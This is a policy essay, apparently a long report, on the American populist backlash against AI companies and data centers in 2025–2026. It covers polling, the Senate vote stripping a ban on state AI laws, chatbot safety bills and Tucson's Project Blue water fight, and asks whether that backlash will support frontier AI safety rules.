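# The Populist Backlash Against AI and the Technology Industry, and Whether It Will Support Frontier Safety Rules

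## What the backlash is, and what frontier safety would require

The populist backlash against AI is the hostility toward AI companies and the wider technology industry that has spread through American politics since 2025. It includes residents who do not want a data center next door, households with rising electricity bills, parents, teachers, illustrators, truck drivers, and politicians who agree on little else. A data center is a building full of computers, and the largest AI data centers draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city. They are the only part of the industry many people will ever see, and much of the anger is directed at them.

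The complaints are varied. In *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*, Lissner (2026), a foreign policy scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes meetings in late 2025 with more than 300 Americans from 29 states. Lissner had come to ask about the country's role in the world, but the participants wanted to talk about AI. They raised electricity bills, data center noise in once-quiet neighborhoods, tax incentives that produced few permanent jobs, their own job prospects, misinformation, and AI's effects on children and on people's ability to think for themselves. This evidence comes from conversations weighted toward swing states, and the essay ends with a platform for the Democratic Party, but the complaints match those found elsewhere.

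Politicians on both the left and the right have taken up these complaints. Lissner names Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Ron DeSantis, the conservative governor of Florida, as leading opponents of data center construction. Lissner also names three Republican senators, Josh Hawley, Katie Britt and Marsha Blackburn, who want tougher AI regulation than President Trump does. On the left, the argument is mostly about money and ownership. Hayward (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders, America's unlikely AI oracle* that Sanders has moved from attacking "oligarchs" to attacking "AI oligarchs".

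Populism is politics that sets ordinary people against a self-serving elite, and it can be left-wing or right-wing. Not every complaint about AI is populist. Someone who objects to the noise of a data center's cooling fans may only want quieter fans, but the complaint becomes populist when they see the fans as one more thing that rich people have imposed on everyone else. In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun defines AI populism as a worldview in which AI is both a technology and an elite political project that people ought to resist. Sun argues that people who hold this worldview care little whether ChatGPT is useful or driverless taxis are somewhat safer.

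AI became a new target for a distrust that is older than the technology. In an NBC News (2026) poll of 1,000 registered voters between February 27 and March 3, 59% agreed that the country's economic and political systems are "stacked against people like me", a level last reached in April 1992. The share had already risen from 34% in 2002 to 57% in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

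### What the rules would oblige companies to do

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, using very large computing resources. Frontier safety rules govern how those companies develop, test, secure and release these models, to prevent two kinds of disaster. One is catastrophic misuse, such as a person with little training using a model to make a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which advanced AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop them.

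Frontier safety proposals vary widely in strictness. Most would require companies to test each new model for dangerous abilities, protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and report serious incidents to a government. Stricter versions would give outside inspectors access, or let a regulator block a release or halt training if tests find dangerous abilities. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is among the milder versions. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state.

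Lower electricity bills would not make frontier models safer. A company could pay full price for its power, recycle all of its cooling water and compensate every worker it displaces, and still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen. And a strict licensing system for frontier models would leave a family's utility bill about the same. So whether the backlash will support frontier safety depends on politics. The voters, senators and campaign groups who fight AI companies over bills and jobs might also push for rules on the models, or at least refuse to help the companies block them.

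It also matters whether Congress or the states write the rules. Federal preemption overrides state laws or forbids states to pass their own. Companies tend to favor it because one national standard is easier to follow than fifty. But Congress has passed no frontier safety law, so a preemption statute that didn't replace the state laws would leave the country with fewer safety rules than it has now. The Trump administration has also tried pressure short of preemption. Lissner describes a December 2025 executive order that threatened to deny federal funds to states with "the most onerous and excessive laws" on AI.

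### What Americans think of AI

NBC News also found that 57% of its voters thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, while 34% thought the reverse, with a margin of error of about three points. When voters were asked how they felt about a list of 14 people, groups and places, 26% were positive about AI and 46% were negative. Only the Democratic Party and Iran had a worse balance. The dislike has persisted so far even though 56% of the same voters had used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or something similar in the previous two or three months.

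Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest run of comparable survey answers. Since 2021, it has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It most recently surveyed 3,488 adults, in June 2026.

| Survey date | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
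| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all the change came in the first half of 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, though the 2021 question also described AI in slightly different words. The series has stayed flat since then, even as the backlash has become a political force. This may be partly because the three answers show which way a person leans but not how strongly. Someone who was mildly worried in 2023 and is furious now would give the same answer.

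Other questions do show opinion worsening. In a Quinnipiac University poll of March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* also reports that attitudes had been improving and then worsened. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center found no change between spring 2026 and its next survey. Both times, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the coming decade and 18% expected a positive one. Whether Americans have recently turned against AI therefore depends on which of these questions one trusts.

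Americans' answers about AI depend on how the question is worded. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five recent high-quality surveys and finds more negative than positive answers in all of them, although the size of the gap varies with the question. That result is solid, but it has exceptions. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), by Blue Rose Research, a firm that measures which messages win support for Democrats, reports that 44% of respondents were optimistic about "the future development" of AI and 41% were pessimistic. On AI's long-term effect on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic, so people can expect the technology to go well and still expect to be worse off because of it.

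The backlash also seems to have become less bipartisan since 2025. In June of that year, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, in figures that a blog reposted as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). By the autumn of 2026, several polls found Democrats considerably more worried than Republicans. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the poll behind ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. These polls asked different questions from Pew's, so their party gaps can't be compared directly with the 2025 gap. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026),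 based on a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, also reports that views do not closely follow party.

Americans agree more about what the government should do. In an AP-NORC poll (Associated Press, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), 64% said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. The CBS News respondents mostly wanted AI slowed, but very few wanted it stopped, because they also want the United States to stay ahead of China. In the Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

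The view that AI is moving "too fast" gives only a loose mandate for frontier safety rules, because it covers very different worries. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the AP, worries mainly about self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 day and night, but also brought up *The Terminator*. A politician could address the worry about trucks without addressing the one about killer robots.

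Neither party has a clear polling lead on AI. When NBC News asked which would do a better job on the issue, 20% said the Republicans and 19% the Democrats, while 33% said neither would be any good.

### Breadth, intensity and salience

Breadth is how many people hold a view, and intensity is how strongly they hold it. Salience is how much the issue matters to voters when they choose a candidate, whichever side they take. Politicians seeking reelection pay the most attention to salience. Most of the figures above measure breadth. The ABC News poll, in which 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good, gives some idea of intensity.

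In a hypothetical district of 1,000 voters, 700 favor a law requiring companies to test their frontier models and 300 oppose it. Only ten of the supporters will choose a candidate based on the law, while the other 690 will decide on prices, immigration or party. Among the opponents, 20 will choose based on the law, perhaps because they work in the industry. A candidate who backs the law therefore gains ten votes and loses 20, despite its 70% support. Even if 200 of the supporters feel strongly about the law, that alone doesn't change the result, because a person can detest AI and care more about the rent.

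AI ranks low among voters' concerns. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the November 2026 congressional elections, placing it 11th of 16 issues. The figure was 54% among supporters of Democratic candidates and 34% among supporters of Republicans. Even 44% overstates how much AI matters to voters, because respondents could call as many issues very important as they liked. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter gave that rating to about eight issues.

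AI ranks lower when people have to come up with an issue themselves. In July, Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) asked voters which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress in their district to talk about, and AI was not among the answers that at least 4% gave. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) also asked senior congressional staff in the spring for the three issues that would matter most to voters, and 6% included AI or data centers, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living.

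Blue Rose Research ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues early in 2026, but no other issue had gained as much importance over the preceding year. Some of the concern did reach the ballot in November, in the form of concern about data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress. Those voters were answering a prompted question about data centers, so the result is little evidence of how many votes depended on the safety of AI models.

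### Opposition in other countries

Nearly all of this evidence is American, but similar fights have broken out elsewhere. In Ireland, data centers used about a fifth of metered electricity in 2023. Two opposition parties to the left of the government, People Before Profit and the Social Democrats, had pressed in parliament in 2021 for a ban or a moratorium (a temporary legal halt). The governing coalition, which then included the Greens, declined. In Chile, residents of Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, campaigned against a Google data center over its use of water. An environmental court partly reversed the project's permit in 2024, and Google said it would start again with a design that used less water. The left-wing government of the time was drawing up a national plan to attract more data centers. Neither dispute produced a national left-right partnership like that of Sanders and DeSantis,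 but two countries are too few to say whether the American pattern is unusual.

### Five questions about each case

The American backlash between July 2025 and December 2026 ran through Congress, town halls, utility elections, courts, and in a few instances violence. The same five questions apply to each episode:

- Who mobilised?
- Over what grievance?
- For what demand?
- With what result?
- Did the result touch the development of frontier AI?

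Grievance and demand need separate answers because the same grievance can lead to different demands. Anger about electricity bills, for example, might lead people to demand a discount, a different site, or a national halt to AI construction. The result means what took effect, which is often less than what a sponsor announced.

The fifth question needs a strict test, because almost any episode would pass a loose one. The answer is yes if an episode changed how a company trains, tests, secures or releases its most capable models, or if it protected a law that does so. A canceled or delayed data center counts only where there is evidence that it slowed frontier work, since the company may build elsewhere. A campaign can succeed even if the answer is no. Residents who set out to protect their water and did so achieved their goal, and most of them never claimed they would make models safer.

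## The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to keep state AI laws, July 2025

On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from President Trump's budget bill a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. It was the first big defeat the backlash had dealt the technology industry in Congress. Republicans controlled both chambers, their leaders had initially supported the provision, and it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Both sides called the provision "the moratorium", though it had nothing to do with halting data centers.

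### How a ban on state laws got into a budget bill

The idea came from Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In May 2024 he proposed a "learning period" in which states would hold off on regulating AI. He modeled it on a 1998 law that barred state taxes on internet transactions, according to R Street's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI plans in early 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all asked for federal law to override state AI laws, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. TechNet, a trade group, suggested halting only state laws on developing frontier models, until national standards existed.

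House Republicans wrote a much broader provision, which would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law that regulates AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (text reproduced in Hung 2026). That covers software that screens job applicants as well as frontier models. Sullivan (2025) notes in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* that the provision was in a section about modernizing federal computer systems. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the provision and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

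Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but a budget bill can pass with a simple majority if each part of it mainly concerns the budget. A ban on state AI laws doesn't, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal funding. The bill would add $500 million to a federal program that pays for rural broadband, and states that took a share would have to suspend their AI laws.

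Earlier drafts also put the program's existing $42.5 billion at risk. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document opposing the ban, the federal government could, for example, cancel Utah's $317 million and then offer it back with the ban as a condition. The parliamentarian, who rules on what may go into a budget bill, surprised lobbyists fighting the ban by approving Cruz's approach, but then reopened the question. After that, a state risked its older money only if it accepted some of the new money.

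### The weekend deal and the vote

Opposition had been building for weeks. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*, it included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Democrats held 47 Senate seats, counting allied independents, so they needed four Republicans to remove the provision. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky opposed it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee did too, but on Sunday, June 29, she made a deal with Cruz to shorten the ban from ten years to five and exempt state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness.

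The deal fell apart over the phrase "undue or disproportionate burden." That night, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that the new text spared those laws only if they put no such burden on AI systems. Their example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Almost everyone the act burdens is an AI company, so it would probably have lost its exemption, and the child-safety laws might have too.

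Advocacy groups got the analysis to Senate leaders the next day. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who hosts the *War Room* podcast, and the conservative activist Mike Davis began calling Blackburn's office. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, gives more weight to a letter from 130 organizations that made the same legal point. By Monday night Blackburn had backed out of the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in backing an amendment to strike the whole provision.

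The 99 to 1 result makes the fight look more lopsided than it was, since the outcome probably depended on one or two Republican votes. Even Cruz voted to strike the ban. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only no vote, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, says he was voting against all amendments on principle. Neil Chilson, a prominent supporter of the ban, said the near-unanimous vote was a way to save face, and Mowshowitz sees no reason to doubt it. Mowshowitz also quotes a reporter who still counted only three likely Republican opponents after Blackburn walked away. The political scientist Baobao Zhang, in Maxwell School's *Zhang weighs in on the AI moratorium defeat*, says the White House may have given up the ban to get the rest of the bill done by July 4, which it did.

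### What the winners wanted to protect

Some opponents were mainly concerned about children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass a law protecting children from AI, and the Texas legislature would not meet again for two years. In Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Paxton objects to the idea that "we beta-test on our kids". Blackburn wanted to protect musicians as well as children. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, wrote on behalf of the Republican governors that they supported Trump's AI ambitions but did not want states to lose the power to protect their citizens.

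Others were simply hostile to the companies. Davis told Bannon's viewers that the ban was an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025). Many of these conservatives believe that social media companies silenced them during the pandemic and around elections. Democrats mostly argued for consumer protection. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell talks about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

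Frontier safety was a small part of the public argument. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in the *New York Times* that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national backstop. Greene said she would not vote for "skynet and the rise of the machines", but her sentence was about states' rights and mentioned the machines only in passing. In June, Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) had described Bannon and others on the right warning about AI that improves itself beyond anyone's control. Mowshowitz therefore slightly overstates the case in writing that almost nobody except Joe Rogan raised catastrophic risk publicly.

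The deal Blackburn accepted on Sunday is better evidence than the speeches. It would still have suspended frontier safety laws for five years in any state that took the money, and she abandoned it because it failed to protect children and musicians. Transformer concluded that anti-tech groups had won, not AI safety, and guessed that a ban confined to laws on extreme risks would have passed. That may be too pessimistic, since Paul's and Greene's objections about states' powers would have applied to a narrow ban too. Still, safety groups could not have won on their own issue. They helped build the coalition and supplied the legal analysis that broke the deal, but senators voted as they did because of other people's grievances.

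### The split on the right

Before and after the vote, supporters of the ban mainly argued that 50 sets of state rules would slow companies down and that this would hand the lead to China. In AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, said that a patchwork of state rules threatened to "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the case in military terms, and Cruz told the Senate that China would be pleased to see the ban fail.

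Few of their conservative opponents disputed the goal of beating China. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told AP that everyone in the movement wants to beat China but that they have "different prescriptions for doing so". The two sides disagree about whether state laws slow American companies enough to matter. Obsolete notes that China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does and has been catching up anyway.

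In the same article, the ban's supporters were asked for two state laws that a company could not obey at once. Chilson answered that state bills used 57 different definitions of AI, which is a nuisance but does not make the laws contradictory. Matt Schruers, who runs an industry association, gave a better example in December 2026. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he points to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. But that conflict is about children's safety online, and the White House had by then promised to leave most state laws on that subject alone.

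Other objections on the right concerned the industry's interests and beliefs more than the number of rules. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, said Sacks represented an industry whose interests clash with those of Trump's voters. He wanted Trump to listen instead to child-safety advocates, religious Americans and workers (Weigel 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Ron DeSantis urged followers to reject the "transhumanist" strain in AI (Caldwell 2026, *Here Comes the AI Backlash*). Transhumanism is the hope of using technology to surpass human limits, which many Christian conservatives see as an attempt to replace God's creation.

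Speakers at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025 made similar arguments. Hawley attacked transhumanism. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who fears that advanced AI could destroy humanity, raised that fear alongside complaints the audience already had about mass unemployment, addictive apps and damage to family life. He also argued that racing China on AI would sacrifice the happier future that conservatives want for their children.

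By 2026, part of this wing was asking directly for frontier rules. In May, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a letter urging the president to test and approve powerful models before release, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Trump backed out of signing an AI order that same week. Bannon promoted the cause at the Pro-Human Assembly in September.

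### Companion chatbots and the GUARD Act

The demand that left and right most clearly share is about companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or a romantic partner. In September 2025, bereaved parents testified to a Senate subcommittee. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after using the companion app Character.AI, K-12 Dive reports. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam also died by suicide, are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death.

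Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act that October. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to tell users they are not human. Companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors, or solicit them to harm themselves, would face criminal penalties, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that some civil liberties groups call the bill's language too broad.

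The bill then needed a vote of the full Senate, where a related measure, the Kids Online Safety Act, has stalled. The House and a Senate committee have backed rival versions of that act, and in October 2026 Paul blocked an attempt to pass the Senate's version quickly, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. That month, New York enacted its own limits on AI companions for minors.

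None of this would change how a company builds a frontier model. A company could comply with the GUARD Act by checking ages and closing its companion product to minors, while keeping the same underlying model. Hawley and Blumenthal also wanted frontier rules, and in September 2025 they introduced a separate bill to require federal testing of the most advanced systems. But of the two bills, only the GUARD Act won unanimous support in committee.

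### The ban comes back with exceptions

According to UnHerd (2025), lobbyists and the administration tried again in November 2025 to pass the ban, this time in the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out again. Trump signed an executive order on December 11 instead. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025), the order told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and tie broadband money to them, and two other agencies to look for grounds to override state rules.

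An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the states' laws stayed enforceable unless a court or Congress acted (ZwillGen, 2025). The task force existed by January 2026, but the other agencies' work was stalled in the spring, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The pressure may have had more effect in Colorado, which faced lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department and replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May.

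The order called for federal legislation that would spare state child-safety laws and some state laws on data centers. The framework that the White House sent Congress in March 2026 kept those exceptions. States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, and decide where data centers go, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The framework would protect most of what the 2025 coalition had fought for, but not frontier safety laws.

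Blackburn called the framework a roadmap and welcomed the administration to the discussion. Republican leaders also hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*. This is close to the trade that Transformer had expected to succeed, but Congress has not yet passed it.

### What the vote did for frontier safety laws

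No state had a frontier safety law in force when the Senate voted. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed one such bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act only weeks before the vote. The version it passed required developers of powerful models to conduct safety testing and risk assessments. An industry super PAC later tried to keep the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, out of Congress.

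Newsom signed SB 53 about three months after the vote. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Several large developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so its main effect on them is to prevent them from quietly stopping. In December, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an amended RAISE Act that was closer to California's law.

The House version of the ban would have made both laws unenforceable until 2035. The final Senate version might not have, because it bound only states that took the new broadband money. Obsolete calculates that New York's whole share of the program came to 0.3% of the state budget, against 22% in Montana, so New York could have turned down the new money and kept its law. A future governor might have chosen differently, and a five-year or ten-year ban could have discouraged legislators from trying. Even so, the vote did less to save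 these two laws than it might appear.

The attempt to ban state AI laws may also have helped their supporters. Prominent national Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had lobbied against SB 1047. A consultant who advised opponents of the ban told Obsolete that pushing it through a Republican budget bill had made it harder for national Democrats to oppose state AI rules. Newsom and Hochul both later signed AI bills, which fits that account, though the texts were milder than those their legislatures had once passed.

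Protecting such laws was a main aim for some of the organizers, such as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI. It does not appear to have been the main aim of any senator whose vote was in doubt. The fight is now over the terms of a federal law to replace state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft bill that would freeze state laws on how AI is built for three years but also make the largest developers publish safety plans and hire outside auditors. By November the bill's Democratic sponsor wanted stronger state laws to remain in force.

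Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, is unusual in having a frontier bill of his own. It would require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He withdrew it in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it. Fiefia opposes the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Yet Keith reports that at a panel in December, Fiefia wanted states to keep responsibility for children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

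## Water: Tucson's Project Blue

Five weeks after the Senate vote, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to supply water to a complex of data centers planned for the desert at the city's edge. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, called the plan Project Blue. A 2023 county memo named Amazon's cloud business as the intended user, according to the Arizona Daily Star, though Amazon said after the vote that it had made no commitments. Residents also complained about electricity and secrecy, but water was the main issue, and it is also the most common objection to data centers in national surveys.

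### What Beale proposed

In June 2025, the supervisors of Pima County, which surrounds Tucson, voted 3 to 2 to sell Beale 290 acres near the county fairgrounds. Beale wanted the city to annex the land so that the project could use city water. The City of Tucson's *Project Blue*, a web page for residents, lists the first phase's expected benefits as $250 million in taxes over ten years and 180 permanent jobs. Beale would also pay for a pipeline, worth more than $100 million, to carry reclaimed water, which is mostly treated wastewater. The first phase would use drinking water for up to two years, until the pipeline was ready. Beale promised to replace every gallon, either by funding conservation or by paying the city about $750 per acre-foot.

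Beale planned two sites that would together use about 1,910 acre-feet of water a year, or roughly 620 million gallons. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, enough to cover an acre to a depth of one foot. When the city manager, Tim Thomure, gave the yearly total at a public meeting, someone asked how it compared with a golf course. He answered "four golf courses at buildout", the Arizona Daily Star reported. The table has more comparisons, based on the city's figures, yearly deliveries by the city utility, Tucson Water, and an estimate of farm use from Jon Post, the mayor of nearby Marana.

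| Compared with | Acre-feet a year | Project Blue's 1,910 acre-feet equals |
|---|---|---|
| Tucson's drinking water deliveries | about 88,000 | 2% |
| Tucson's reclaimed water supply | about 32,000 | 6% |
| Reclaimed water that customers now use | 11,000–14,000 | 14–17% |
| One golf course | about 480 | 4 courses |
| One acre of irrigated farmland | 4–5 | 380–480 acres |
| One household | 0.25 | about 7,600 households |

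The project would therefore have used about as much water as one mid-sized farm. But nobody was farming the site, so all of it would have been new demand. Government Technology reported that Project Blue would have become Tucson Water's largest customer. The city also already puts unused reclaimed water to use, storing some underground and releasing some into the Santa Cruz River, where it supports wildlife, though part of that flows out of the region. The Watershed Management Group's *Pima County’s Plan to Add Multiple Data Centers is Not Compatible* pointed out that residents had been cutting their own use for two decades. Many saw no reason to give the savings to Amazon.

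Secrecy made the anger worse. Officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and the local station KGUN 9 reported that nobody had published the projected water use until the city put up its web page. By then the county had agreed to sell the land.

### The council's vote

The No Desert Data Center Coalition formed that summer to stop the project. One of its organizers, Lee Ziesche, was also working on a campaign, started by members of the Democratic Socialists of America, to replace Tucson's private power company with a public one. About 800 people came to one public meeting and more than 1,000 to another. Chamber of commerce leaders and many in the construction trades supported the project.

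On August 6, the mayor and the council, all Democrats, voted unanimously to end the negotiations and drop the annexation. According to AZ Luminaria (2025), Paul Cunningham feared that households would end up paying for the project's power supply. Nikki Lee objected to "putting the burden on our communities to advance the AI race". Lane Santa Cruz said the buildings would serve "private profit and government surveillance", which was the closest the debate came to discussing what AI might do. Thomure, who had argued that the city could supply the water, said afterwards that it was up to the council to decide whether it should.

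### How data centers use water

Almost all the electricity a computer chip uses turns into heat, which a data center has to remove continuously. In evaporative cooling, water absorbs the heat and flows to a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates. Each liter that evaporates carries off about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, and the operator has to replace that water. Salty water corrodes the equipment, so many companies use drinking water, although Amazon, Meta and Apple increasingly use treated wastewater, according to WIRED (2025).

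A closed loop circulates the same water through sealed pipes for years, but it only moves heat away from the chips. If a cooling tower then removes that heat from the building, the data center still uses a lot of water. A company's promise of a "closed loop" therefore doesn't by itself mean that the data center will use little water.

Air cooling avoids the tower by using fans to blow outside air over the pipes. When the air is too hot to cool the water enough, compressors chill it, as in a home air conditioner. The fans and compressors run on electricity, so saving water usually means using more power. In Tucson the compressors work hardest on summer afternoons, when households also need the most power for air conditioning.

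A large data center with evaporative cooling can use 4 million gallons of water a day, while some operators of air-cooled centers say theirs use less than 10 million gallons a year, according to *Data centers guzzle Arizona’s water and power. We calculated how much*. At those rates, the evaporatively cooled center would use as much water in less than two and a half days as an air-cooled one uses in a year.

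Air cooling takes extra electricity, so some of the water saved at the data center may be used at a power plant instead. Coal, nuclear and most gas plants boil water to drive turbines, then use more water to cool the steam. They return most of the water they withdraw, but the part that evaporates is lost to the local supply and counts as consumption. Solar panels and wind turbines use almost no water, so the net savings depend on where the extra electricity comes from. Jonathan Koomey, a researcher who has studied the subject for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told WIRED that power plant water should not count toward a data center's total, since hardly anyone counts it for other industries.

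### What Beale built instead

Beale Infrastructure kept the land and switched to air cooling with a closed loop. It could have done this from the start, but said in a statement after the vote that it hadn't prioritized such designs because the city wanted the reclaimed-water pipeline. According to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025), Amazon withdrew after the switch and Beale began talks with Meta. State regulators approved the project's electricity contract 4 to 1 in December 2025, and the county completed the land sale on Christmas Eve.

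Beale now expects to use 17 to 22 acre-feet of water a year, mostly in kitchens and bathrooms, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site*. Under the old plan, the site would have used 870 acre-feet a year. Filling the cooling loop also takes one to three million gallons, and the makers recommend replacing that water every five to ten years. State permits let Beale pump up to 96.5 acre-feet a year, about a ninth of the amount in the old plan.

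The campaign saved a great deal of water, but the city lost its new pipeline, and the water the project still uses comes from wells on the site. The original plan would eventually have used treated wastewater. Before the redesign, the project's power demand was 400 to 600 megawatts, about a fifth of the local utility's capacity. KGUN 9's *Land prep begins for Project Blue construction* reported that opponents were still worried about electricity when crews began clearing the site in spring 2026. A judge had just rejected their claim that the county hid the purpose of the rezoning.

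The fight continued during construction. In May, Thomure discovered that a contractor was trucking city water to the site to control dust, and he demanded compensation. The contractor then blamed its dust violations on the loss of that water. In July, a recycling business stopped selling water to the crews after a public backlash (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*). By December the wells were finished, and Beale hoped to complete the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). The project was originally planned to open in 2027.

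That delay does not appear to have affected frontier AI. Amazon said it would continue to consider other regions, and the city had described data centers like this one mainly as cloud infrastructure. According to KGUN 9's *Data center moves forward*, the council in neighboring Marana approved another Beale project in January 2026, an air-cooled data center on about 600 acres that construction workers loudly supported.

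### The dispute over the numbers

Andy Masley is the best-known critic of popular claims about AI and water. He runs a Washington group in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good. He denies taking industry money and worries about the dangers of advanced AI.

In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that the data center Google proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. Masley (2025) pointed out in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* that this implied each resident used only about 0.2 liters a day, too little to survive on. Hao (2025) traced the mistake to a government document that gave cubic meters as liters, understating residents' use by a factor of a thousand. With the correct units, the data center could have used 5.33 billion liters a year,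 about 1.05 times the residents' 5.10 billion.

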